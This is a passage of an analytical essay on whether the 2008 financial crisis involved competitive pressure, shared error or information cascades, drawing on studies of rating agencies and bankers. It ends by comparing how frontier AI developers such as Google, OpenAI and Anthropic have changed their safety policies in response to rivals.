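The second and third comparisons depend on the gap between the AAA share of a deal that an agency's model allowed and the share the agency granted. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) measured this gap for 916 CDOs, using one top agency's main model. An earlier draft (2009) reported that the AAA share was on average 12.1% larger than the model implied, and that 84% of the adjustments were upward. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, it allowed 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest share, the agency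 added almost nothing. The manager's experience and extra protections such as insurance didn't explain the pattern.

The agency also applied its AAA standard leniently. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. Taking both problems into account, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade.

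An agency might have good reasons to depart from its model, since analysts know things that a model leaves out. The 2013 study therefore examined whether the departures followed the rival's view. It compared the two agencies' assumptions on 716 CDOs that both had rated, and found that they often disagreed. Their estimates differed by 30.3% on average for how likely the underlying loans and bonds were to default, and by 57.2% for how correlated the defaults would be. Yet in the wider market, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% by value.

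Moody's and S&P reached agreement partly by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed a AAA share of a deal ten percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P went about seven points above its own model. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient by the same amount, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5 points. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but bankers could selectively tell one what the other was thinking.

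If the agencies were learning from each other, each should have become stricter when its rival was stricter, as well as more lenient when its rival was more lenient. S&P did move in both directions, which may mean it was learning from Moody's. But banks also tended to size their tranches to Moody's model, so S&P may have just been approving some tranches that were smaller than it would have allowed. Moody's moved clearly only when S&P was more lenient, which fits fear of losing business better than learning.

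The later downgrades are also evidence against the learning explanation. If the adjustments had reflected useful information, the CDOs that received them should have held up at least as well as others. Instead, a one-standard-deviation increase in the size of S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a further S&P downgrade by 93%. S&P also later cut its ratings more than Moody's did on the CDOs whose collateral S&P had originally thought riskier, so it seems to have still believed its own estimates when it overruled them.

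Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found a similar split inside a single agency. The department that rated new deals had different financial incentives from the department that monitored old ones, and it used more favourable assumptions. Because both departments were in the same firm, the difference is hard to attribute to ignorance of each other's methods.

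Issuers also selected agencies, as with Kolchinsky's rejected deal and the tranches that Moody's declined to rate. Griffin and colleagues cite evidence from Benmelech and Dlugosz that securities held by CDOs suffered more downgrades if they had only one rating, which is consistent with issuers having failed to get a second. But that study's data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. In later data on the CDOs, the odds of default for those rated by only one of the two big agencies were roughly a third of the odds for those rated by both. Only about 11% of the CDOs had a single rating, so this comparison is less reliable than the one on adjustments.

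### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Becker and Milbourn studied a market in which issuers had little choice of rating agency. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. A company could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't drop the other two. If Moody's and S&P's ratings became more generous as Fitch grew, ratings shopping by issuers would not explain it.

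In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn found that where it grew more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted default less well. In one version of the default test, when Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade. When its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

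Fitch chose where to expand, so it might have done best in industries that were hard to rate. Becker and Milbourn checked this with ordinary accounting figures, which predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong as elsewhere. They also found similar evidence when they replaced Fitch's actual growth with growth predicted from its 1995 share alone. Their preferred explanation is that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation. This differs from copying a rival deal by deal, and the study doesn't show that Moody's or S&P imitated Fitch.

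The findings don't apply directly to CDOs, where Fitch was already well established. Competition also doesn't always make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn mention a study of insurance companies in which S&P's arrival as a second agency made ratings more informative.

### How one mistake reached every investor

Investors treated a second AAA rating as a second opinion and accepted lower interest in return. Griffin and colleagues estimated the difference at about 0.04 percentage points on CDOs rated by both agencies, worth roughly $1.5 million on an average deal. If two agencies each have a 30% chance of missing a bad deal, both will miss it 9% of the time when they work independently, but 30% of the time when the second always follows the first. Investors couldn't see how much the agencies had adjusted, and the interest rates they accepted did not reflect it.

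The same mistake could also affect ratings twice, because the bonds inside a CDO already had ratings. If the agencies had rated the mortgage bonds too highly, they then based the CDO's rating on those inflated ratings. Other banks' purchases of its AAA tranche added no evidence that it was safe if those banks had all relied on the same two ratings.

The agencies cut their high ratings much faster than they had issued them. Evidence of falling house prices emerged in late 2006, but Fons dated the first downgrades of subprime securities to June 2007. Many more followed in July, when Prince said Citigroup was "still dancing". Institutions that could hold only investment-grade securities had to sell those that lost that rating. Others could no longer tell which remaining AAA ratings to trust. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that 64% of downgrades of complex securities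 in 2007 and 2008 involved home loans. CDOs built from other asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide.

Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate subcommittee's staff called the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, the "immediate trigger" of the crisis. "Trigger" seems about right, because the borrowers would have defaulted whatever the agencies did, but every holder learned of the trouble at once from the downgrades. The downgrades also came from the agencies the holders had relied on, so an investor with no other evidence had almost no basis left for judging the securities.

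### What reform changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, called for tighter regulation of the rating agencies and more disclosure. According to Zhou and Kumar (2012), in *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies*, it proposed to hold the agencies liable for erroneous ratings. The act also aimed to make regulation depend less on ratings, which would give investors less reason to buy a security for its grade alone.

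Dodd-Frank also called for issuers to disclose which agencies they had approached. This would help with shopping, because investors could ask why an agency's rating was missing. It would do much less about catering, because if both agencies have already agreed to the bank's figure, no rating is missing. Griffin and colleagues wanted the agencies to publish their assumptions, their fees and every departure from their models, so that outsiders could see when an agency had overruled its own model. They welcomed a new SEC rule requiring agencies to report how their ratings had changed after the initial grade.

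Liability proved harder to impose. Companies pay their auditors too, as Congressman Darrell Issa pointed out at the 2008 hearing, and some AI developers pay outside evaluators. Sean Egan, whose small agency Egan-Jones sold its ratings to investors, replied to Issa that auditors could lose lawsuits if they were badly wrong, while rating agencies were rarely held to account because their ratings counted as opinions. Dodd-Frank would have exposed the agencies to liability as experts, but the SEC indefinitely delayed that part in July 2010, according to Griffin and colleagues.

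Egan wanted investors to pay for ratings again, which would have suited his own firm, Egan-Jones. Some evidence supports him. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2012 working paper by Xia, which found that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's corporate bond ratings, whereas Becker and Milbourn had found that competition from Fitch, which issuers paid, made them worse. Fons blamed issuer payment for much of the damage but still opposed the change, because an investor can wait for someone else to buy a rating and then use it free, and because he thought ratings should be public if regulations referred to them. Issuers still pay for most ratings from the three big agencies.

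## Who followed, who held back, and what they believed

Moody's and S&P had evidence against the securities but overruled their own models to win business. UBS trusted their ratings and mostly believed that its holdings were safe. The table compares what the firms in the finance cases did and believed, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, two big New York banks that held back from part of the boom.

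| Firm | What it copied | What its own evidence said | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide | Any loan a competitor offered | Its chief executive thought some of the loans were toxic | Fear of losing business |
| Fannie Mae | The newer loans that Wall Street was buying | Its model called for higher fees than it often charged | Lost market share, with some pressure from housing goals |
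| Citigroup's buyout lenders | Terms that favoured private-equity firms | Its chief executive thought the terms were bad for lenders | Fear of losing clients and staff |
| Citigroup's CDO desk | Nothing clearly, though rivals held the same tranches | Ratings put the chance of default near zero | Shared error |
| UBS | The leading banks' range of businesses | Its analysts warned about subprime loans but not top-rated tranches | Pressure to catch up, then shared error about safety |
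| Lehman Brothers | Perhaps its rivals' growth | It was exceeding its own limits | Desire for growth, then a bet that the market was too gloomy |
| Moody's and S&P | Each other's leniency | Their models often supported smaller AAA tranches | Competition for fees |
| Goldman Sachs | The mortgage business, until December 2006 | Its mortgage traders were losing money daily | Acted on its own evidence |
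| JPMorgan | Much of the mortgage business, but few super senior tranches | The tranches paid too little for their risk | Acted on its own evidence |

Firms that made or graded the loans tended to know of bad news and carry on, while the banks that kept the safest-looking tranches tended to think there was none. But much of the evidence for this is what people wrote or said, sometimes years later and with lawyers present.

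### What bankers did with their own money

Someone who expects house prices to crash is unlikely to buy a second house. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used this idea to test whether people who worked in mortgage securitisation saw the crash coming. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's biggest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced their property deals from 2000 to 2010 through public records. The managers worked at 176 firms, including Citigroup, Countrywide, Lehman Brothers and UBS.

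Cheng and his colleagues compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because many worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom. If the managers had expected the housing crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more.

In 2005 the managers made about 12 purchases of a second home, or of a more expensive replacement, for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts remained after adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, but the gap with the lawyers was less certain. The managers were also no quicker than either group to sell homes before the crash. In Southern California, where the boom was much bigger than in New York, the gap between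 managers and analysts was even larger, although that comparison involved only 52 people.

These decisions cost them money. By the end of 2010, the managers' returns trailed the analysts' by 4.5 percentage points, in a calculation that assumed each person held only homes and cash. Buying and selling after the start of 2000 accounted for 2.7 of those points. Managers who issued mortgage securities did about 6 points worse on their trades than those who invested in them. If the issuers had known they were selling securities ahead of a housing crash, they would probably have made better decisions about their own homes.

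The managers may have bought houses because they had big bonuses to spend, but their purchases don't suggest that they expected the bonuses to stop. A manager who expected that should have bought a cheaper house relative to his current income. Instead, the average price rose from 3.2 times income before the boom to 3.4 times during it, much as it did for the analysts. The managers also didn't put down smaller deposits, which would have left more of the risk with their lenders.

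Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise "somewhat flimsy" and pointed to a mansion owned by the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund that had bet against mortgage securities. People do buy homes for reasons other than profit, but this example doesn't explain why the managers bought more than analysts who also had money to spend and families to house. Cheng and colleagues raise a better objection themselves. They couldn't see the managers' other investments, and some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, though this was difficult and expensive.

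A preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. This result deserves less weight because the published abstract doesn't mention it. If it is right, some people with relevant knowledge were more careful, and not everybody was bound to make the managers' mistake.

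Chief executives had much more at stake. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010; journal version 2011) studied 95 American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his own bank worth more than eight times his annual pay. If he had known that the bank was heading for disaster, he would have had a strong reason to sell.

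More than three-quarters of bank chief executives reported no share sales between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008. The average chief executive started with about $61.5 million of shares and lost $31.5 million, while the median loss was $5.1 million. Executives also had to report any transactions that would have protected them from a fall in the share price. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for these and found none.

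They then found that banks did no better, and if anything did worse, when their chief executives had more to lose. A one-standard-deviation increase in what a chief executive stood to gain from a 1% rise in the share price was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or granted more options did no worse than others, after adjusting for size and other differences.

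The study is good evidence against the idea that most chief executives knew a crash was coming and got out. It is weaker evidence that pay didn't matter.

- The losses start at the end of 2006. A chief executive who had already taken $50 million out of his bank and then lost $31.5 million was still well ahead.
- The count of sales leaves out shares that executives acquired by exercising options and sold at once. Mozilo's sales at Countrywide, which is in the sample, were probably of this kind.
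- Shareholders can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else. At 30 to 1, a 10% rise in a bank's assets earns them $3 for each dollar of capital, but a 10% fall costs them only the dollar. The bank's lenders bear the other $2, unless a government does.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge that some chief executives may have expanded in subprime because they feared losing their jobs if their banks failed to grow. An executive who followed rivals for that reason could still have kept his shares, hoped for the best and lost a fortune. The study therefore weakens the case for deliberate plunder much more than it weakens the case for competitive pressure.

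### Why a bad loan could look safe

Bankers could think a loan was terrible and still expect to get the money back, so the house purchases may be consistent with the emails in which bankers called their own products rubbish. Cheng and colleagues note that the emails that came out in lawsuits were mostly from people who issued CDOs, much the same sort of people as those in their study.

Suppose a borrower takes out a $190,000 mortgage on a $200,000 house and stops paying after a year. If the house is now worth $220,000, selling it pays off the loan even after $10,000 of costs. If it is worth $160,000, the lender loses $40,000 after the same costs. The borrower is equally unreliable in both cases. A banker who was sure that prices would rise could therefore mock such a loan and still buy a second home.

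*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) puts this belief at the centre of the crisis. The losses of mortgage companies and banks nearly brought down the financial system, while some of the biggest winners, such as the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, had little or no previous experience of mortgage investing. The paper uses this evidence against the popular story that insiders sold unsuspecting borrowers and investors loans they knew would fail. If that story were true, the insiders should have got rid of the risk and outsiders should have taken the losses.

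They also tested the claim that lenders had tricked borrowers with low initial payments that later jumped. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84% were making the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, and only 12% were paying more. The interest rate on a common type of subprime loan made in January 2005 rose from 7.5% to 11.4% two years later, with no jump in missed payments. Similar loans made in January 2007, whose rate never rose, did far worse. This is consistent with falling house prices being the main problem, because the later borrowers had bought near the peak.

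The remedy depends on what lenders believed. Requiring lenders to keep part of every loan should discourage those who know a loan is bad, but it does little to deter those who expect rising prices to cover any default.

Equitable Growth's *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, a commentary on the paper, objects that ordinary borrowers had nowhere to get a sensible forecast of house prices and were betting several times their wealth. It adds that other people's mistakes don't excuse the regulators. These objections challenge the idea that optimism leaves nobody to blame, but they don't refute the claim that people were too optimistic.

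The argument also has a gap. Foote and colleagues say that buyers of mortgage securities had plenty of information and used it to measure the risk accurately, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that some institutions never examined what they bought. Both may be right about different buyers. A lender can be optimistic about house prices and also check borrowers less carefully because it plans to sell the loans. Cheng and colleagues cite many studies that found such laxity, and they think bad incentives and mistaken beliefs probably reinforced each other.

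House prices alone cannot account for the losses on super senior tranches either. Prince's colleagues at Citigroup had told him that prices would have to fall by 30% nationwide before the bank had problems. An index of house prices in 20 big cities eventually fell by more than 30%, but Citigroup's $8 billion loss came in October 2007, before the steepest falls. Its staff must therefore have been wrong both about how far prices would fall and about how the tranches would react. Foote and his colleagues themselves point out that the top-rated tranches of ordinary mortgage securities did much better than those of CDOs, although the same banks built both from subprime mortgages.

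### Did the belief come from rivals?

The house purchases, shareholdings and foreclosures are evidence about what people believed, but they don't show that people believed it because of what other firms were doing. Similar models could have made each bank just as confident on its own. Cheng and colleagues cite the journalist Michael Lewis, who reported that prominent traders did not think house prices could fall nationwide at once, a view anyone could have reached from the historical record.

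In the study of home purchases, managers at 19 firms bought more in some periods than stock analysts at the same firms, so working for an optimistic bank doesn't fully explain their optimism. But managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did about 7 percentage points worse on their own housing trades than managers at the firms whose shares did best. Cheng and his colleagues mention groupthink as a possible cause. Managers could have picked up their optimism from coworkers, from competitors at conferences like the one in Las Vegas, or from the same forecasts. We can't tell which from the property records.

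Researchers would need a bank's own dated estimates of the risk, and a record of when it found out what its rivals had done, to show that it had learned from them. If the bank was learning, its estimate of the risk should fall after a well-informed rival buys and rise after that rival sells. The estimate should hardly change if the bank knows the rival is copying someone else. The most convincing evidence would come from a case where some banks could see a rival's position and others, by accident, could not.

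The UBS case is close to such a test, because the bank's managers stayed confident after some competitors began cutting back in the third quarter of 2006. But this is evidence against a cascade only if UBS's managers knew about the cutbacks.

### What Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan saw

For most of the boom, Goldman Sachs created and sold mortgage securities like its rivals, and it held many of them. In December 2006 its mortgage traders lost money on about ten days in a row. The losses were small for a bank of its size, but David Viniar, the chief financial officer, called a meeting on 14 December, and Goldman decided to reduce its exposure. During 2007 it bet, on balance, that subprime securities would fall.

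Goldman noticed early partly because it valued its positions every day at roughly the price it could sell them for. If a $1 billion holding falls from 100 cents on the dollar to 98, a bank that does this records a $20 million loss the same day. Viniar could ask why a usually profitable business kept losing money without having a theory of the housing market. A bank that leaves the holding at 100 because the rating hasn't changed records no loss, and the bad news may stay with a trader who would rather not report it.

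Daily valuation gives a bank evidence of losses that doesn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, but only if the assets have market prices. Super senior tranches hardly traded, so banks valued them mainly with models. A bank could value everything daily and still record no losses on these tranches, because its model would produce the same high value each day.

JPMorgan had a different advantage: it knew the product unusually well. Its bankers had helped develop the super senior tranche in the 1990s, when they used it to pass on the risk of corporate loans. A decade later, the heads of its investment bank couldn't see how a similar tranche built from subprime mortgages could pay enough to be worth holding. JPMorgan also collected payments on home loans, and in autumn 2006 it saw more subprime borrowers falling behind. It cut its subprime holdings and kept few super senior tranches.

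Much of this account comes from JPMorgan's own people, who knew by then that they had been right. Some of its rivals also had early data on missed payments, and Countrywide had plenty. The holdouts may have differed because somebody senior saw the data and was willing to give up revenue because of it. Luck probably played a part too, since among a dozen big banks a few were likely to reduce their holdings at a good moment. JPMorgan still lost heavily on other home loans.

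A bank that refused to keep the tranches gave up the thin interest on them and risked losing its whole CDO business. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that by the end of the boom, this business depended on banks keeping the tranches. A bank that would otherwise have created $20 billion of CDOs a year for a 1% fee would lose $200 million a year in fees for as long as the boom lasted. JPMorgan could afford this because it had many other businesses, but a smaller bank that had specialised in mortgages would have found it much harder.

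Goldman's change of course cost less because it came only a few months before the market turned. If the boom had lasted another two years, its bets against subprime might have lost money every month, and Viniar would have had to explain why Goldman was falling behind.

### Why rivals learned so little from them

In the three-firm example, a single refusal stopped every later firm because they could all see it and knew what it meant. JPMorgan's refusal was easy to misread, because rivals couldn't tell from the league tables whether a bank sold few CDOs because it thought they were dangerous or because it was bad at selling them. UBS's consultant had compared UBS with the top three firms in each product, which left out any bank that had deliberately stayed out of that product.

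Goldman's behaviour gave rivals a misleading picture of its views. It did not announce its bets against the mortgage market, and it kept selling mortgage securities to customers in 2007 after it had begun making them. A rival who saw a new Goldman CDO that spring could reasonably have concluded that Goldman was still optimistic about subprime mortgages. In 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle SEC charges over one such deal. It admitted no wrongdoing but acknowledged that its marketing materials had been incomplete.

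Even when Goldman revealed its view, a firm on the other side of a trade could dismiss it. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on CDOs and had to hand over cash as security if their value fell. In late July 2007 Goldman, using its own lower valuations, asked for about $1.8 billion, and AIG disputed the amount. Less than two weeks later, Joseph Cassano, who ran the AIG unit behind these contracts, told investors on an earnings call that it was hard to imagine any realistic scenario in which AIG would lose even $1 on them (quoted in Cheng and colleagues).

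Cassano was talking about defaults and Goldman about market prices, so each could think the other had missed the point. But AIG trusted its own analysis over the judgement of one of the best-informed traders in the market, which doesn't look much like a firm setting aside its own evidence in favour of a rival's. Within 14 months, AIG needed a government rescue.

### The ABX index

Until 2006, it was hard for pessimists to affect the price of subprime risk. Investors who distrusted a mortgage security could refuse to buy it, but the bank would sell it to somebody less worried, so the price mostly reflected the views of people who liked it. Betting directly against house prices was also hard. Cheng and colleagues cite the economist Robert Shiller's finding that repeated attempts to create markets for such bets had failed to attract enough trading.

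The ABX index, which began trading in January 2006, let pessimists bet against subprime mortgages without owning any. Each series tracked the cost of insuring securities from 20 recent subprime mortgage deals against loss, with a separate index for each rating. Everyone in the market could see the prices, and a price near 100 meant that traders saw little more risk than when the series began. If the price fell from 100 to 70, someone who had bought insurance on $10 million at 100 would gain about $3 million.

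The index for the lowest-rated securities it covered fell sharply in early 2007. Traders at Goldman, UBS, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch could all use it to value their holdings and to bet against the market, yet UBS added to its super senior tranches that spring.

Public evidence such as the ABX should easily break a cascade, but the ABX didn't clearly contradict what the banks believed, so their persistence is weaker evidence against a cascade than it seems. The index for AAA securities stayed close to 100 until July 2007. A manager holding top-rated tranches could compare it with the index for weaker tranches and conclude that market prices supported his view that the weaker tranches were in trouble and the top ones were fine.

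That was a serious mistake for anyone who held CDOs, because many of them consisted largely of the same sort of lower-rated securities that were falling. The ABX price was public, but only someone who understood how a CDO worked could see what it implied for the CDO's value. The ABX was also a fairly small market, in which frightened traders could push prices too far, so a bank had some excuse for doubting them. By July, when the AAA index fell too, selling was very hard.

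### How much of the boom was a cascade?

Competitive pressure best explains why lenders made so many bad loans. Fannie Mae, Citigroup's buyout lenders and the rating agencies all had some evidence against what they were doing, and so did Countrywide, if the SEC's allegations are right. None of them seems to have gone ahead because a rival's choice convinced it the evidence was wrong. Testing the loans better would have changed little as long as a competitor was willing to make them.

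The best explanation for why large banks kept so many of the securities is that their managers made the same mistakes. They trusted the ratings and the models, and their own house purchases and shareholdings suggest that the wider optimism was sincere. Rivals also influenced them, mainly by making the business look attractive. UBS wanted the kind of revenue other banks were earning, but it didn't get its view of the risk from them.

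An information cascade in the strict sense seems to have played the smallest part among these firms. None of them clearly had evidence of trouble and disregarded it because of what its rivals had bought. A cascade was most likely among the pension funds, insurers and smaller banks that bought the top-rated securities. They knew little about the loans and could see that respectable institutions were buying. But most of them could also see the AAA rating, and buyers who each trust the same rating can all make the same mistake without a cascade. Showing a cascade would require finding buyers who doubted the rating but were reassured by other buyers' purchases.

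Expecting a rescue was probably not the main motive either. Governments saved several big banks in 2008, but shareholders still lost heavily, including the chief executives who had kept their shares. A possible rescue may have mattered more to the banks' lenders, because it would protect them.

These causes depended on one another. Competition would have produced far fewer bad loans if investors had refused to buy them, and investors would have lost much less money if lenders had kept their standards. It is less clear that the boom also needed a cascade, though evidence of one would be easy to miss. Executives who are angry about a product write emails about it, but an analyst with a mild doubt may never write it down if he sees that five bigger banks have bought the same security and decides he is probably wrong.

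## How frontier AI developers have responded to one another's releases

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, often have to decide whether to accept a risk just after a rival has accepted it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic have published rules on what they may do if another company goes ahead with a dangerous system. These rules are more explicit about following rivals than most of the banks' records, but the companies wrote them for the public, whereas much of the best evidence about the banks came from emails that their senders never expected investigators to read.

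### Spending on AI is a separate question

People who compare AI with 2008 often mean that investors may be putting too much money into AI. *The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, supports that worry. It treats the boom as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue, so each company spends partly to take business from the others.

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If each maximizes its expected profit, each spends $25 billion and has an even chance. Their chances would be the same if each spent $5 billion, but then either could gain by spending more. One paper estimates from company accounts and disclosed deals that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and perhaps three times in markets where demand responds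 less to price. AI companies have also borrowed money and taken stakes in one another, so one company's failure could spread to others.

A crash of this kind would cost shareholders and lenders money, but it wouldn't show whether developers had judged the dangers of their models correctly. A company could lose $25 billion on a harmless model, or spend very little and release one that helps people make weapons. Debt may still lead companies to take more risks with safety, because a company with large debts needs revenue soon and can't easily afford to delay a release.

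### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Early in 2023, press reports described an internal Google presentation on how the company planned to respond. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was trying to get products approved faster. Google had set up a fast track, the "Green Lane", that pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve it more quickly. It also wanted to let teams developing AI conduct their own reviews, and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI.

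In the three-firm example, each firm launches only if it thinks the chance of harm is below 5%. A rival's launch can change a firm's decision in two ways. It may convince the firm that harm is less likely than it thought, as in a cascade, or it may lead the firm to loosen the 5% limit because it would now lose more by waiting. According to press reports, Google planned to loosen its limit, which fits a fear of losing business better than a cascade.

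ChatGPT gave Google some real evidence about how the public would react to a chatbot that made mistakes, and Google may have concluded that it had been too cautious about that reaction. But companies don't usually speed up reviews when they want to find out whether their products are safe, and faster reviews probably gave Google less private evidence about its own products.

In February 2023, Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology to add a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) quotes Nadella as saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Prince had described dancing as something Citigroup had to do while the music played, whereas Nadella wanted credit for making a rival do it. Later that year, Nadella called his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder (2023). If Google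 did accept more risk because of Bing, it was responding to a threat that Nadella came to think he had exaggerated.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also developed frameworks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a mostly critical commentary by Mowshowitz, counts their frameworks among the successes of Anthropic's policy.

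OpenAI acknowledges some of this borrowing in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which notes that two of the company's internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which capabilities to track. So developers have copied precautions as well as products, whereas the banks in Silva's study imitated only their riskier competitors. However, a framework requires little of a company until one of its models is dangerous enough to trigger it, so adopting a framework is a weak test of whether a company will follow a cautious rival.

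OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the "Critical" level if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

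The framework also has a clause on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what rivals' systems already make possible. If another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, the clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own safeguards for that kind of capability, which presumably means lowering them. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised to first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

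Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and a rival's block only 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they blocked only 70% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company would set the minimum standard for all of them, much as one reckless lender could for Countrywide. Unlike Countrywide, OpenAI would have to announce the change. The condition on overall risk might also rule it out, but OpenAI itself decides whether an adjustment meets that condition.

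OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary assessments of whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to these assessments. A rival's release could therefore make safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered any requirement, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

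OpenAI's framework also makes it harder for standards to drift by using a fixed baseline. To decide whether a model reaches the High level for biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help the model gives a novice with the help available from the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Suppose five models in a row each make a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the model before. The fifth makes success 61% more likely than it was at the start, but a developer that compared each model only with its rivals' latest would see a 10% increase each time. Anthropic uses a similar comparison for new kinds of weapon, and gives the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. With a fixed baseline, a rival's release can't make a model count as less capable, though it can still change which safeguards a developer thinks are worth having.

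### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up with them (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

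The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so one company can't keep it low alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that making unilateral commitments hadn't seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

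*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes a second reason, less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause if a model crossed a danger threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare that one had. That could have misled everyone else about the risk.

Anthropic's argument resembles Prince's claim that no big bank could stop making buyout loans alone. Like Prince, and unlike a firm in an information cascade, Anthropic wants a common rule. It wrote that the best way to implement its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

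But Prince said that holding back would lose Citigroup staff and market share, while Anthropic said that holding back would make the world less safe. Both reasons could be sincere, and a company with a strong commercial position may well be able to do more safety research. However, concern for safety and concern for revenue both favour carrying on, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it didn't claim to be reacting to any particular release.

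In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but the promise depends on its rivals' progress. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

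The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Under the July wording, however, Anthropic's promise could lapse before any rival released anything, since a competitor that was catching up might be enough to end its lead. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause when the promise doesn't apply, which it says it would "strongly consider".

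Anthropic's plans for some less advanced dangers don't depend on what rivals do. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections. OpenAI's clause could in principle let the company lower its safeguards in this area.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
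| What a rival can change | Safeguards for one kind of capability | The promise to delay a highly capable model |
| What must happen first | A rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Main limit | Safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's | Anthropic may still choose to delay |
| What the company must publish | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are stronger | A comparison with competitors, if it relies on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high |
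| Who approves | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and a safety officer, plus the board and a separate trust if marginal risk plays a major role |

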